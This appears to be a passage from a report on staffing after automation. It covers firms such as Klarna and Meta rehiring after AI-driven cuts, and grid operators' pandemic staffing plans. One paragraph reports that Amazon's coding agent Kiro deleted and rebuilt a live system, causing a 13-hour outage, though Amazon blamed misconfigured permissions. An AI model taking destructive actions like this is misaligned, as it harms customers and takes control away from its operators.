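In 2025 and 2026, several large companies hired people or cancelled cuts after relying heavily on AI. The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. According to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, citing the Associated Press, Klarna dismissed many customer-service staff, relied on chatbots and then had to start hiring again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had gone too far in cutting costs. However, Klarna has said that its workforce shrank mainly because it stopped replacing people who left. It also kept the chatbot, so the reversal suggests that Klarna cut too many people, but not that it would have been better off without automation.

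Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than it expected. It still uses AI to improve quality but combines it with the engineers' expertise. This is limited evidence about staff cuts, because some of the 350 already worked at Ford, and the company was not reported to have dismissed engineers when it introduced the tools.

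24tv.ua also describes a survey by Robert Half, a recruitment company, in which hiring managers said their firms were reopening posts they had closed mainly because of AI or automation. Their reasons included needing more human oversight than expected and being unable to reproduce the knowledge that staff had built up. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it has an interest in this finding, but the second reason matches HSE's much older warning about unwritten knowledge. Rehiring former employees may not solve the problem, since some no longer trust the employer and others will want higher pay.

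Meta planned a much larger change, according to the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Executives began a reorganisation called Project OT in January 2026, with one round of changes planned for May and another for November. They wanted AI to take over much of the daily work, with smaller teams of people overseeing it, and considered cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its employees on 20 May, but had called off planning for the November cuts the night before.

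*Meta nhận ngay kết đắng khi dùng tác nhân AI*, a Vietnamese summary of the investigation, reports that Meta has confirmed the project, the two planned rounds and the 60% scenarios for some teams. TechRadar's *Meta thought AI could do the job instead of humans* reports that Meta denies ever planning to lay off 60% of its whole workforce. Reuters could not determine why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Employees were in revolt, some investors were questioning the spending on AI, and internal data suggested that the agents were not delivering the expected productivity.

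The most useful figures for staffing come from internal posts, on which Meta declined to comment. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, lists four changes from a year earlier:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that gave users new or better features | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
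| Time staff spent fixing those incidents | +70% |

If the first and third figures cover the same systems, the number of incidents per code change fell by more than half, which a manager could present as an improvement in safety. But the staff's workload depends on the total number of incidents and the time each takes to fix, which rose by about 21%. If a company had 70% more of this work and 10% fewer people to share it, each person would spend 89% more time on it.

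TechRadar quotes Reuters as saying that infrastructure teams were reporting "reliability warning signs" caused by the surge in AI coding. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, gave the first two figures in early June, only about two weeks after the layoffs, so those figures mostly show what happened when agents wrote more code. They can't show how the smaller workforce coped.

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon customers use to track their cloud spending failed for 13 hours in part of China. The press reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it deleted and rebuilt the system it was working on. Amazon confirmed the interruption but blamed an employee's wrongly configured permissions, not AI. It then required a colleague's review for access to live systems. Neither explanation involves staff cuts, but the new review takes up engineers'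 time, which a company has to include when it decides how many engineers it needs.

These cases can't show how often cuts fail, because a company that reverses a large cut attracts reporters, while one that gets by with fewer people has little reason to publish a before-and-after comparison. Among the cases described earlier, the refinery whose consultants found that it could safely cut its console operators by 30% comes closest to a success, but the consultants chose the example. A study that listed companies when they announced their cuts and followed all of them for several years would provide better evidence.

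### Grid operators in the pandemic

A sudden shortage of staff leaves no time for a trial, so an organisation needs to decide in advance whom to protect and what work to postpone. Companies that run electricity grids had to do both in March 2020. Their operators were hard to replace because the job takes months of training, the operations manager of NYISO, which runs New York's grid, told Greentech Media (*New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*).

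NYISO had kept a pandemic plan for more than 20 years without needing it. NYISO's *Grid Operators Isolated but Unified in Keeping New York Lights On* (2020) describes how 37 volunteers (31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities workers and two catering workers) moved into trailers at two control centres about 15 miles apart. The day shift worked at one site and the night shift at the other, so one infected person was less likely to disable both. The volunteers stayed for eight weeks, according to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026).

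NYISO kept seven operators on each 12-hour shift rather than running the grid with a skeleton crew. That took 1,176 hours of work a week, or about 38 for each of the 31 operators. If illness had disabled one site's crew, operators at the other site would have had to average about 76 hours each, so NYISO also needed outside help. Power Magazine's *NYISO Workers Now Living at Grid Control Centers* reports that the utilities Con Edison and National Grid could take over its reliability work and practised doing so every year.

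Other operators took less drastic steps. California's grid operator isolated its control-room staff from the rest of the building and kept the crews of its two centres apart. The Texas operator alternated shifts between its main and backup control rooms. PJM, which covers 13 states and the District of Columbia, moved to 12-hour shifts and prepared to house staff on site.

PJM's *Best Practices for Control Centers to Limit the Spread of the Coronavirus* (2021) recommends establishing minimum staffing, including support staff, and considering a reserve of retired operators and former operators now in other jobs. It also lists possible grounds for isolating staff on site, such as a confirmed infection in the control room or the number of healthy operators left. Companies should also set criteria for ending the emergency measures. Without them, temporary crews and postponements can easily become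 permanent.

Training, maintenance and checks were among the first things to give way. On 18 March, the US energy regulator FERC (2020) and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, relaxed three kinds of requirement:

| Requirement | What the regulators allowed | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of grid operators | The pandemic as an acceptable reason for missing it | 31 December 2020 |
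| Periodic actions required by the reliability standards | The same, decided case by case | 31 July 2020 |
| On-site audits | Postponement | At least 31 July 2020 |

A company had to notify the authorities if it used uncertified operators or expected to miss a periodic action, so someone outside the company knew what it had not done.

Power plants in PJM's survey also reduced their planned spring shutdowns, kept contractors off site except in emergencies, and cancelled job interviews. NERC (2020) reported that many owners and operators had postponed or cancelled the maintenance they normally do before summer, though it still expected enough generating capacity to meet demand.

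Postponing this work was reasonable for a few months, especially as daytime demand in New York was unusually low. At the invented works, delaying the yearly valve test by four months would raise the average probability of failure on demand from 0.01 to about 0.013 and the expected yearly loss from $2,250 to $3,000. The works could accept that while two operators were ill. But unless somebody set a new date for the test, the delay could last for years, even after the operators returned from sick leave.
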